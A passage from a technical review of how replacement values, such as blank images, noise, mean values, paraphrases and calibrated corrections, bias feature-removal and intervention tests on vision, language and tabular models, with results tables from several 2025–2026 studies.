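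The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings. The model refused more in 10 of these and less in 7. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0 per cent of the harmless requests on their own and 74.1 per cent with the blank image. The table gives some of the other results. In a second run, Zhang and colleagues tested the filler, which is neutral text with as many tokens as the image.

| Setting | Harmless requests refused, text only (%) | With blank image (%) | Shift, blank | Shift, one photograph | Shift, filler text |
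|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 40.0 | 74.1 | +0.73 | +0.86 | −0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5 | 15.6 | +0.69 | +0.63 | +0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 50.3 | 77.6 | +0.52 | +0.53 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.8 | 27.8 | −0.54 | −0.49 | −0.05 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning on | 12.9 | 2.4 | −0.64 | −0.54 | +0.41 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 22.9 | 3.0 | −0.95 | −0.92 | −0.19 |

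The two editions of Qwen3-VL-8B refused almost the same share of harmless requests when given no image, but adding a blank image raised one edition's refusal rate and lowered the other's. So a tester can't correct for a blank image by subtracting the same amount from every model's result.

The photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank image. Their shifts had a correlation of 0.97 across the 22 settings, and 0.93 when the requests came with twenty different photographs. The size of the blank image mattered little in most settings. The smallest version gave at least 77 per cent of the usual shift in 11 of the 12 settings where a smaller image was possible. Filler text moved the threshold much less than the image did, or in the opposite direction, in 11 of the 15 settings with a clear shift. In the other four, including Gemma-3-12B, it moved the threshold about as far as the image or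 further, so the added length may explain the shift there.

The likely explanation is that most of these models react to the presence of image tokens, whatever the picture shows. A photograph and a blank rectangle both supply these tokens, but filler text doesn't. Tests of the models' internals support this. The models process tokens from left to right, so an image placed after the request can't change how they represent the request. Refusals still changed clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order, which means the image can affect refusals at a later stage.

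Zhang and colleagues then stopped all later tokens from attending to the image tokens. Out of 100 harmless requests, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct had refused 46 without an image and 82 with one, and it refused 55 with attention blocked. They also calculated the average change that the blank image makes to this model's internal state just before it starts its reply. Adding this change to the model's state on requests without an image raised refusals from 44 to 65; with a random change of the same size, it refused 39. The image therefore seems to act largely on the final choice between answering and refusing. The attention-blocking tests covered only five models and gave an unclear result for one of them. They also don't explain why the same blank makes some models refuse more and others less.

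For Qwen3-VL-2B, the photograph shifted the threshold by 0.86 relative to the text alone, but by only about 0.13 relative to the blank image. A tester who wants to know whether the photograph's content matters should compare it with the blank image, because both inputs contain an image. To measure the effect of attaching any image at all, the tester should compare with the text alone.

### Black, white, grey and noise

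Testers who settle on a null image still have to choose its colour. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared four null images on 500 questions about pictures the model had not received. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 72.6 per cent of the questions with black, 73.2 per cent with white, 73.6 per cent with noise and 74.6 per cent with grey. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the test can't rule out small differences. It also covers only one model, and another, Cosmos3, responded differently to grey than to noise.

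The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. With a black image, the model answered 72.4 per cent of the questions under the ordinary prompt. It answered 99.8 per cent when asked for a direct answer with no explanation, and 52.8 per cent when told to rely on the visual evidence.

The colour mattered more in Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, where the null image had a different purpose. They trained a small network to estimate whether a vision-language model's answer would be correct, based on the model's internal state just before it replied. For questions that the model answered correctly, the training also compared this state with the state that a blank image produced. It added the penalty

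max[0, margin − (confidence with real image − confidence with blank)].

The penalty disappears once the network's confidence is sufficiently higher with the real image than with the replacement. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried replacing the image with black, white, noise, a blurred copy and a copy with its pixels shuffled. Black gave the best estimates on every measure. After training with this penalty, a correct answer had a 78.6 per cent chance of getting a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, up from 75.3 per cent.

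These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Ahmed and colleagues counted how often the replies contained an answer, while Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how useful an internal state was for training. Suppose a model answers whenever some internal score is above 0. If a black image produces a score of 1 and a white image a score of 3, the model answers both times, but a network that reads the score can tell the images apart. Black's success in training is not evidence that black is neutral, because training benefits from a strong contrast, whereas a substitute in an input intervention should provoke as little reaction of its own as possible.

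A model can also learn to recognise blank images without learning to check whether an image fits the question. Ahmed and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different kinds of examples and tested them with black images and wrong images from the same subject area, such as a different X-ray. The table shows how often each copy answered as if the image supported the question.

| Training examples | Black image (%) | Wrong image, same subject (%) |
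|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 |
| Correct images only | 100 | 93.6 |
| Correct and blank images | 0 | 91.6 |
| Correct, blank and wrong images | 0 | 17.0 |

The copy trained on correct and blank images passed the blank test perfectly, but when given the wrong image, it still answered more than nine times out of ten. A test of whether a model uses an image's content should therefore include other real images as well as a blank.

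### Scoring responses and decisions separately

The tester should classify each reply before comparing decisions. Useful classes are a usable answer, a refusal or remark that the image is missing, and an empty or incomplete reply. Searching for fixed phrases is an unreliable way to find refusals when models reply in ordinary sentences. Ahmed and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse with a set sentence. A search for that sentence found no refusals in the original model's replies to questions with blank images, but a judge model classified 26.9 per cent of those replies as refusals.

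Many researchers therefore use a language model as the judge. *MIRAGE* (2026) sent questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without an image, and GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or showed uncertainty. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gave its judge nearly the same instructions but used blank, noise and unrelated images. Its basic prompt asked the tested models for a direct answer without an explanation. Wording of this kind greatly increased answering in the test by Ahmed and colleagues, so some of the answers *Detect Before You Leap* counted may be due to the prompt.

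The judge needs information about the image the model received. Ahmed and colleagues compared a judge that received only the reply with one that also received a description of the image. The judge with the description classified 136 replies as acknowledging a blank image, and the reply-only judge counted 33 of these as ordinary answers. In one case, the reply-only judge classified a correct description of a completely black picture as an invented scene.

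After this step, the tester can compare decisions on the questions that got a usable answer both times. The report should give the share of unusable replies in each condition and the share of usable decisions that changed. It should also show how often each decision occurred with the null image, since a default answer such as Qwen's STOP would be counted as usable.

Dropping the refusals can bias the comparison, because models don't refuse at random. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about documents, and half the questions are easy to guess from their wording. Without the documents, it answers those 50, 10 of them differently, and refuses the rest, so 20 per cent of the usable answers changed. Most of the other 50 answers might also have changed if the model had given them, so the 20 per cent may understate how much it relies on the documents.

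Ahmed and colleagues put 4,751 questions to five models with and without the images. When the image was missing, the models declined to answer an average of 43 per cent of the questions about scanned documents, but almost none of those about microscopy. Among questions that received usable replies both with and without the image, the image raised accuracy by 77 percentage points for documents and 3 for microscopy. The models thus declined most often where the image mattered most, so removing the declined questions leaves a sample that is easier to answer without the images.

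GPT-5.5 was an extreme case, returning nothing for 78.9 per cent of the questions without an image and 38.4 per cent with one. Only 805 of its questions remained for the comparison. A limit of 128 tokens per reply may have caused many of the empty replies. Across models and subjects, the correlation between answering without the image and gaining accuracy from it was −0.41 with GPT-5.5 included and −0.69 with it excluded.

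The tester can also report how much the missing decisions could change the result. If all the original replies were usable, the share of decisions that would have changed is at least (1 − u) × k, if no refusal hides a change, and at most (1 − u) × k + u, if every refusal does. In the document example, this range is 10 to 60 per cent. For the driving model with 54 unusable replies, it would be 0 to 37.5 per cent if none of the usable actions changed.

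## Checking a replacement and correcting the model's reaction

A removal test needs a replacement value that removes the information in a feature but still leaves an ordinary input. These aims conflict whenever the rest of the input reveals something about the feature. A replacement that fits the rest of the input repeats some of that information, while an unrelated one creates an unusual combination.

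Two normally distributed features with a correlation of ρ, such as height and weight, illustrate the conflict. If a tester replaces the weight by conditional sampling, the new weight fits the height but has a correlation of ρ² with the original weight. At ρ = 0.8 this is 0.64, so the new weight retains much of the original information. Marginal sampling removes the correlation with the original weight, but the new weight often doesn't fit the height.

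### Eleven substitutes for image patches

*Back to the Baseline*, posted in December 2025, measured how well eleven substitutes met both aims on ImageNet photographs. Five were single colours: black, a random colour, the mean and median colours of the dataset, and the mean colour of the image. Two were random noise. Two were made by shuffling pixels, one across the whole image and the other within a small area. The last two were made by treating the image as a sum of waves and scrambling either the strengths of the waves or their positions.

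To measure how much information was gone, the researchers used the network's logits, the raw class scores that it turns into probabilities. They replaced more and more of each image and took a larger fall in the logits as a sign that more information had gone. To measure how ordinary the altered image x′ was, they used its distance from the nearest training image:

distance = minᵢ ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖,

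where h(x) is the list of activations that image x produces in a late layer and xᵢ is a training image. Comparing activations instead of pixels shows how unusual the image is for this particular network.

None of the eleven substitutes did well on both measures. The more information a substitute removed, the further it moved the image from the training data.

The researchers also ran ResNet-50 on images made entirely of one substitute. An image without information should produce nearly the same logit for every class, but for most of the eight substitutes tested, the network confidently predicted one class. Any tester can repeat this check in seconds, but it doesn't show how the network reacts when the substitute covers only part of a photograph.

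Low logits also do not always mean that information is missing. A network may give low scores to an upside-down photograph because it fails to recognise the object, even though every pixel is still there.

### Rankings that change with the substitute

The same researchers tested how substitutes affect two common ways of grading explanation methods. Deletion replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest and rewards a fast fall in the class score. Insertion starts with an image made only of the substitute, restores the highest-ranked pixels first and rewards a fast rise in that score.

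They compared more than 15 explanation methods for ResNet-50 on over 2,000 photographs. Most of the Deletion score came from fairly ordinary images, but the Deletion ranking changed greatly with the substitute, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a suitable one. The Insertion ranking was much more stable, but about 80 per cent of the Insertion score came from off-distribution images. Insertion therefore seems to give high scores to methods that quickly make a strange image look normal, and its stability is not good evidence that it measures importance. Other researchers had proposed subtracting one score from the other as a remedy, but the resulting rankings also depended on the substitute.

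The problem arises even in a linear model. Let f = 4x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10. Setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 4 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 10, so x₂ looks more important. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the output changes by 2 on average for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ looks more important. The rankings differ because the change from zeroing a feature depends on its weight times its value, while the average change from adding noise depends only on its weight.

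*Back to the Baseline* concludes from a similar calculation that ranking features by weight gives the best Deletion score when the substitute is added noise. The proof seems to have a sign reversed. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so replacing the features with the largest weights first gives the worst Deletion score. This doesn't affect the wider conclusion that the two substitutes favour different rankings.

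### Inpainting and a custom blank image

Inpainting does not always satisfy both aims, even when the altered image looks natural. *Back to the Baseline* describes a classifier that recognises a husky only by the snow behind it. If a tester removes the snow, the inpainting model paints it back. Removing the dog makes the model add more snow, which strengthens the evidence for a husky. The class score never falls, so the tester could wrongly conclude that the background is irrelevant.

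In another example, one explanation method selected pixels at random and another selected them in a structured way. The inpainting model produced nearly the same picture from both selections, so both methods got the same Deletion score. The researchers conclude that generated fills are not yet trustworthy enough for grading explanations, but they leave open the possibility that fills from better generators could be.

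One proposed method makes a separate blank image for each network. A program adjusts an image until the activations just before the network's last layer are close to zero, while keeping the strengths of its spatial frequencies typical of real photographs. The resulting images differ greatly between networks, which supports the claim that no single image is blank for all of them. In the tests, this replacement offered a better compromise than the other eleven.

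Part of that advantage comes from the design. If the last layer receives only zeros, the logits equal its biases, so they cannot contain information about an object. Zeros also help on the distance measure, because an all-zero state is never further from the training data than the size of the smallest training activation. Neither guarantee applies when patches of the blank image are mixed with real pixels, as they are in most removal tests.

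### What distance measures miss

An altered image's distance to the nearest training image has no natural scale, so a tester should compare it with the same distance for new, unaltered images. Even a normal distance doesn't prove that the test is sound. A flatworm covered with black squares may be close to training photographs of crossword puzzles because the network mistakes it for one. An inpainted snowy field may also be close to real snowy fields when the inpainting has removed nothing.

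The Mahalanobis distance compares a point with the centre and shape of a whole cloud of data:

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)].

Here a is the list of values under test, μ is the mean of the ordinary lists, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each value varies and how the values vary together. In the earlier example of heights and weights, with a correlation ρ of 0.8, a person of 190 cm and 86 kg has a distance of 2, while a person of 190 cm and 60 kg has a distance of about 4.8. The second combination is unusual even though neither 190 cm nor 60 kg is very unusual alone. D² averages 2 for real pairs and 2/(1 − ρ²), or about 5.6, for pairs with a randomly drawn weight.

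This measure fails when the data form more than one cluster. In the two-peak example, where the feature is always +2 or −2, replacing it with its mean gives a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the lowest possible, even though the mean never occurs in the data. The nearest-neighbour distance would reveal the problem, because the nearest real value is 2 units away.

The number of dimensions matters too. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a program for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. When a researcher replaces some of a reward model's activations, the program calculates D and by default flags any value above 2. For normally distributed data, the average D² equals the number of dimensions. One of the reward models Nadaf tested has 4,096 values in each activation, so an ordinary activation would have a distance of about 64. Unless the program rescales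 the distance, a threshold of 2 would flag almost everything. A researcher would also need at least 4,097 samples to estimate an invertible covariance matrix of this size.

### Missingness bias as a number

A tester can also measure the network's reaction directly. Sridhar and colleagues use a formula that they trace to Jain and colleagues, which compares how often the network predicts each class on altered and on clean inputs:

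missingness bias = KL(P_altered ‖ P_clean) = Σ P_altered(c) log[P_altered(c) / P_clean(c)],

where P(c) is the share of inputs for which the network predicts class c. If a network labels half of the clean scans "healthy" but 80 per cent of the masked ones, the bias is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

The formula uses only totals, so individual errors can cancel. If the two labels were equally common and masking changed every "healthy" prediction to "tumour" and vice versa, the bias would be zero even though every prediction had changed.

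The formula can also penalise a sensible response. Suppose 60 per cent of the clean predictions are "healthy" and the tester hides the whole of every scan. A network that had to name a class would do best to choose "healthy" every time. The formula gives this response a bias of log(1/0.6), or about 0.51, because it counts only the chosen class. The bias would be zero if the network reported a 60 per cent probability of "healthy" each time and the formula compared average probabilities.

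### When an unusual state misleads

An unusual input or internal state doesn't always invalidate a test. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines this for replaced activations, but much of the reasoning also applies to inputs.

They first show that unusual states arise easily. Suppose all the ordinary states lie inside a circle of radius r centred at (0, 0). The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is √2 × r from the centre and so outside the circle. Shuffling a column of a table combines values in the same way. If each of 100 coordinates came from a different point, the result could be as far as 10r from the centre. Among convex shapes, which have no holes or dents, only boxes aligned with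 the axes avoid the problem, because any value of one coordinate inside such a box can occur with any value of another.

In tests, three common ways of changing activations in language models all produced states that differed more from natural states than natural states differed from each other.

They call such a divergence harmless if it makes no difference to the claim under test. For example, if a later layer uses only the sum of two activations, changing them from (3, 2) to (10, −5) leaves its output the same. The new state may never occur naturally, but that doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output. The change could still mislead someone who wanted to know what each activation contributes.

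A divergence is "pernicious" if it produces its effect through a part of the network that is inactive in natural states. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three units whose outputs add up to a score, where a positive score means class A. They added the average difference between the A and B states to each B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
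| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered states have positive scores, but the first gets its score from unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. The output alone would not show this, so the experiment seems to confirm that the added difference is how the network represents class A.

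When the researchers moved that altered state to the nearest mixture of the two A states, unit 3 became silent again and the score fell to zero. They take this to confirm that the divergence had caused the effect. But that mixture, the midpoint of the two A states, doesn't occur naturally either. Its score of zero means that the average of two A states is not an A state, so the check has the same weakness as replacing a feature with its mean.

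A divergence can also have an effect only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, another signal affects the choice among three classes. With the first altered state, the network predicts class A as expected until this signal exceeds 0.75, then switches to class C. In natural states, the signal must exceed 1.25 to produce C. A tester who tried only weak signals would have missed the change. Grant and colleagues point out that nobody can test every context, so they recommend reporting the divergence and trying the intervention in several contexts.

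Nadaf's program automatically labels an unusual state harmless if the replacement changes the score difference between two answers by less than 10 per cent, and pernicious otherwise. This rule is too simple, because replacing an important component should have a large effect even if the replacement causes no false activity, and a change that appears only in other contexts can have a small effect in the test.

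Grant and colleagues suggest a better but still imperfect check. They compare an altered state with its natural neighbours to estimate the unusual part, then add that part to many natural states. If the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, they classify the divergence as harmless. They also reduced divergence by adding a penalty when training the method that alters the activations. In artificial data, the distance from natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They warn that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that hidden parts of the network stay inactive.

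### Retraining on altered inputs

If a network reacts badly to a substitute, developers can train it on inputs that contain the substitute. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues used retraining to grade explanations, in a method called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered data and measures how much accuracy falls. They argued that without retraining, a tester can't tell whether accuracy fell because information was missing or because the altered inputs were unlike the training data. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) still describes this shift in the inputs as a major concern with tests that don't retrain.

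Like any method that retrains, ROAR tests a different network from the original. If a credit model uses income but not an exact copy of it in another column, a model retrained without income can use the copy and be just as accurate. Income then looks unimportant, although the original model's decisions depend on it.

Retraining can also teach the network to use the replacement as evidence. If an explanation marks the outline of a whale and the tester blacks out those pixels, the black area is shaped like a whale, and the retrained network could learn to recognise that shape.

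### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues proposed a cheaper repair in March 2026, called MCal, which leaves the original network unchanged and adjusts its logits. If z is the list of logits for an altered input, the corrected list is

R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. MCal chooses both to minimise the average of

L = −log p(c | R(f(x′))),

where x′ is the altered input, c is the class that the network predicted for the clean input, and p is the corrected probability of c. The loss is small when the corrected network gives the altered input the same label as the clean one.

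With two classes, W and b contain only six numbers, and fitting them takes seconds. The loss is convex, so a standard search can't get stuck at a poor local minimum. With 1,000 classes, W and b contain about a million numbers, and the correction may fit its training examples too closely. The method also requires the logits, which companies don't always provide for their models.

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets. They blacked out patches of images for a vision transformer, replaced words with an invented placeholder for Llama 3.1-8B, and filled in mean values for XGBoost. The table shows missingness bias multiplied by 1,000, averaged over different fractions of hidden input. "Built-in handling" refers to blocked attention for the transformer and Llama, and to XGBoost's own treatment of missing values.

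| Dataset | Type | Uncorrected | Retrained | Built-in handling | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Image | 118 | 0.7 | 140 | 7.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Image | 170 | 26.7 | 150 | 8.8 |
| Breast tissue | Image | 187 | 21.9 | 154 | 4.3 |
| MedQA | Text | 161 | 170 | 26.8 | 0.9 |
| MedMCQA | Text | 189 | 152 | 140 | 9.0 |
| Intensive care | Table | 117 | 5.6 | 81.4 | 5.0 |
| Breast cancer | Table | 102 | 5.7 | 213 | 0.02 |
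| Fetal heart monitoring | Table | 106 | 6.6 | 285 | 3.4 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets, and retraining had the lowest on brain scans. Retraining worked well for tables and images but hardly helped with text. XGBoost's built-in handling increased the bias on two tables, more than doubling it on each. Built-in handling also slightly increased the bias on brain scans, although Jain and colleagues had found that deleting patches worked well for vision transformers on ordinary photographs.

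The comparison with retraining gives MCal one advantage, because Sridhar and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each fraction of hidden input but retrained only one network for all of them. A single MCal correction for all fractions usually did worse than retraining. MCal's good results therefore come partly from matching the correction to how much of the input was missing.

They also tried alternatives to the usual substitutes, such as the average colour for images and deletion for words, with mixed results. For chest X-rays, the average colour reduced the bias from 170 to 97, but for breast tissue it increased the bias from 187 to 420.

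A network may also be too confident about altered inputs, or not confident enough, even when it predicts each class about as often as before. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that the changes explanation methods make to inputs systematically lead to unreliable probabilities. Sridhar and colleagues' measure of missingness bias would not detect this, because it counts only the predicted classes.

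### What a correction can conceal

MCal learns to reproduce the predictions the network made with the full input, so it might also hide a real loss of information. But it can't recover information that is missing from the altered logits. If they contain no information, the loss is lowest when the corrected probabilities match the overall frequencies of the clean predictions, which is a reasonable answer when nothing is known.

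A correction can hide a feature's role when other features contain the same information. Suppose the score is f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and are either 1 or −1. For an input of (1, 1), setting x₁ to zero lowers the score from 2 to 1. A correction that doubles every altered score brings it back to 2. The measured effect of x₁ falls from 1 to 0, although x₁ supplies half of the original score. The corrected test shows that x₁ adds no information beyond x₂, but it would mislead a tester who wanted to know whether the network uses x₁.

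Correction can also shrink an effect without removing it. Suppose a network gives a scan a 95 per cent probability of showing a tumour, and 5 per cent when a patch covers the tumour. If half of all clean predictions are "tumour" and the altered logits don't indicate which half a scan belongs to, MCal will return 50 per cent. The effect of the covered area then falls from 90 to 45 percentage points. The 90-point effect reflects how the original network responds to the covered scan, while the 45-point effect reflects how much the covered area adds to what is known about the network's prediction for the uncovered scan.

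The published tests don't show how often MCal hides real effects. Low missingness bias is not enough evidence that it preserves them, because changing labels at random until each class had its usual frequency would also bring the bias to zero. Sridhar and colleagues found that MCal improved accuracy at every fraction of hidden input, which random label changes would not do. They also found that corrected networks reacted less to the removal of the highest-ranked features and counted this as greater robustness, but a correction that hid real effects would give the same result.

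A more direct check would use scans in which doctors have marked the tumour. A tester could cover the tumour in some copies and an equal area of healthy tissue in others. A good correction should undo most of the change caused by covering healthy tissue, but not the change caused by covering the tumour.

### Random values with familiar statistics

Another approach removes a feature's content but keeps its usual statistics. *Ablate-to-Validate* (Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna, 2026) used it to study vision-language models that produce extra internal vectors, called thought tokens, before they answer. Developers intend these tokens to represent visual information such as depth. A model that scores higher with thought tokens may be using their content, but it may also benefit from extra computation or changes during training.

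The researchers kept the image, the prompt and the number of tokens fixed and replaced only the vectors, using zeros, random vectors, random vectors with the usual mean and spread, and copies of the first vector. In some tests they also supplied vectors made from the correct depth map, which should help a model that uses the content. The table shows accuracy for three existing systems: CoVT on a test of two-dimensional vision, Mirage on route planning, and Mull-Tokens on general visual questions.

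| Replacement | CoVT (%) | Mirage (%) | Mull-Tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 76.3 | 63.7 |
| Zeros | 59.0 | 51.5 | 63.4 |
| Random vectors | 21.4 | 74.8 | 63.9 |
| Random vectors with the usual statistics | 74.7 | 76.3 | 63.3 |
| First vector repeated | 76.3 | 75.8 | 63.7 |

CoVT lost 54.9 points when unmatched random vectors replaced its thought tokens, but only 1.6 points with matched random vectors, so nearly all of the larger loss came from the vectors' unusual statistics rather than the missing content. Unmatched random vectors therefore exaggerated the importance of the content, and zeros would have done the same for both CoVT and Mirage. Neither replacement was always safer, since CoVT did worse with unmatched random vectors and Mirage did worse with zeros.

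The matched vectors may still carry some information about the image through their mean and spread. It is also unclear what the test changed in CoVT. The replaced vectors belonged to placeholder tokens, and repeating the first one left the scores exactly the same. This would happen if the vectors were already identical, in which case they could hold little information about a particular image.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models to judge which of several marked points in a photograph was closest to the camera. One version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B represented depth with continuous vectors and another with codes from a fixed list. The version with continuous vectors scored 68.6 per cent normally, 67.2 with random vectors and 67.7 with correct ones. With only 372 questions, differences this small could be due to chance. The version with codes scored 71.2 per cent normally, 51.3 with random codes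 and 80.6 with correct ones.

The result for codes is good evidence that the model used their content. Every random code came from the list the model had learned, so the individual codes were familiar, although their combinations may not have been. The improvement with correct codes is even harder to explain as a reaction to strange input, which would probably lower accuracy.

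## Designing the replacement as a controlled comparison

Even a replacement that the model handles well changes more than the feature under test. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a language model's medical advice depends on the patient's gender, and changes "A 62-year-old man says his chest hurts" to "A 62-year-old woman says her chest hurts". The new words may split into a different number of tokens, which would shift every later word to a new position. The meaning may also change in ways the tester didn't intend, because the same symptom can suggest different illnesses in men and women. If the advice changes, any of these differences could be the reason.

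Medical statisticians have a name for the assumption that such differences don't matter. Treatment variation irrelevance is the assumption that all ways of giving a treatment have the same effect. In an input intervention, the treatment is the feature's new value, a, and its versions are the different edits that produce this value. If eₖ(x, a) is the input x after edit k, the assumption is

f(e₁(x, a)) = f(e₂(x, a)) = f(e₃(x, a)), and so on for every edit that sets the feature to a.

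There is only one way to set a price column to 5, but text can usually express the same fact, such as a patient being a woman, in many ways. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the medical example of breastfeeding, which may be exclusive or supplemented and may last for weeks or months. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that if versions of a treatment have different effects, one person can have several possible outcomes under what looks like a single treatment, so the treatment has no unique effect.

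*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, May 2026) lists three responses from the literature on causation. A tester can define the edit more precisely, check that the effect is stable across several versions of the edit, or estimate the average effect across versions. Defining the edit more precisely makes the result exact but narrow, since the effect of replacing "man" with "woman" in one sentence is not the effect of gender in general.

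In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on decisions such as whether to interview a job applicant, and changed the applicant's gender in several ways. Some edits swapped pronouns, some changed a first name from "Neil" to "Neila", and others added words such as "male". Every gender effect they reported for hiring favoured women, by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points. This agreement makes it less likely that the effects came from accidents of wording. But the published table uses the same mark for edits that had no significant effect and edits that weren't tried on that model, so readers can't tell how often an edit had no significant effect.

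### Gender swaps and paraphrases

Yang and colleagues compared the edit under test with a reference edit, a paraphrase that should not affect the answer. If both edits change the output equally often, the changes are not good evidence that the model reacts to the feature itself.

The first test used 919 multiple-choice questions whose answers don't depend on gender, taken from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. In one version of each question, all the gender words were swapped. In another, GPT-5.2 paraphrased one sentence of the original, changing about the same share of tokens as the swap did. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing at least the observed excess in answer changes if the swap really changed answers no more often than the paraphrase.

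| Model | Changed by gender swap (%) | Changed by paraphrase (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters | 14.9 | 14.1 | 0.272 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 7.4 | 6.0 | 0.038 |

The smaller model changes about one answer in seven when the patient's gender changes, and also about one in seven when someone rewords a sentence. Without the paraphrases, a tester would have reported only the first figure. For the larger model, the gender swap changed more answers than paraphrasing did, but the excess of 1.4 points is only a fifth of the swap's total rate.

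The reference paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit being tested, because larger paraphrases change more answers. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1-8B whether patients could manage at home, and the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 per cent as they went from paraphrasing 5 per cent of the tokens in the patients' descriptions to 60 per cent. A gender swap that alters 2 per cent of a text would therefore look harmless compared with a paraphrase that rewrites half of it.

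The size of the target edit was the number of tokens it inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase whose size was within half a percentage point of the target edit's. In one 58-token message, the gender swap changed a single token, so the paraphrase only replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

They used this method to re-analyse MedPerturb, an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to a patient's gender and style of writing. MedPerturb has 100 descriptions of patients. For each one, a model answers three questions, which are whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they need resources such as tests or a referral. The four edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add uncertain words such as "maybe", or add colourful language such as "really" and exclamations.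 Combining the four edits with the three questions, two Llama models and five measures of change gave 120 tests.

Only five of the 120 tests remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, and all five concerned colourful language with the smaller model. Chance would produce an average of about 0.5 significant results at this threshold, so the effect is probably real. On the question about managing at home, colourful language changed the answer 17 percentage points more often than its paraphrases did. But some of this difference may come from poor matching. For edits that changed more than a fifth of the text, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came close enough to the target amount of change, and the rest changed too little.

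The paraphrases for the gender edits matched almost perfectly, and neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question. But with only 100 descriptions, the study could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

### How to measure the change

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of answers that change. It misses changes in probability that leave the answer the same. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95 to 85 per cent, the model still answers "yes". For each prompt, Yang and colleagues therefore also calculated the KL divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

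JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q).

P and Q are the answer probabilities before and after the edit, and M is their average. With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The fall from 95 to 85 per cent gives a JSD of about 0.02.

The test is paired, because some prompts are easier to disturb than others. For each prompt i, the tester calculates

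Dᵢ = JSD(original, target edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

and tests whether the average of D is above zero. A borderline case that reacts to any edit then adds to both terms and largely cancels out.

The other two measures, mutual information and the phi coefficient, describe how closely the yes-or-no answers before and after the edit agree. They fail when nearly all the answers are the same. Llama 3.1-8B answered "yes" to the question about tests and referrals for 99 of the 100 patients. In simulations based on these answers, neither measure ever detected an effect, however large, but KL and JSD did.

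A method that finds so few effects might be too strict, so Yang and colleagues tested it by swapping the gender words and asking, "Is this patient male?" The swap changed 87 per cent of the smaller model's answers and 96 per cent of the larger one's, far more than the paraphrases did. They also asked this question after adding one year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer. For the smaller model, only one of the five measures crossed the usual threshold, and only narrowly. The larger model showed little effect. These checks show that the method can detect a very large effect, but not that it can detect a small one.

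### A small bias in a consistent direction

The method did find gender bias in a test on professional biographies. Two Qwen3 models had to decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Yang and colleagues expected that changing a man's biography to a woman's would lower the score for "professor", which they calculated as the logarithm of the odds of "professor" against "nurse". They fitted the equation

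score after gender swap − score after paraphrase = β × d + error,

where d is 1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. A negative β means that the swap moves the score in the expected direction.

For the 32-billion-parameter model, β was −0.485, so a swap to female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 38 per cent. The test used 4,472 biographies, so this effect is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. Yet the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did, because most scores were far from the point where the answer changes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, on a separate set of 1,724 biographies, this difference was 0.3 points and not significant, but β was still −0.551.

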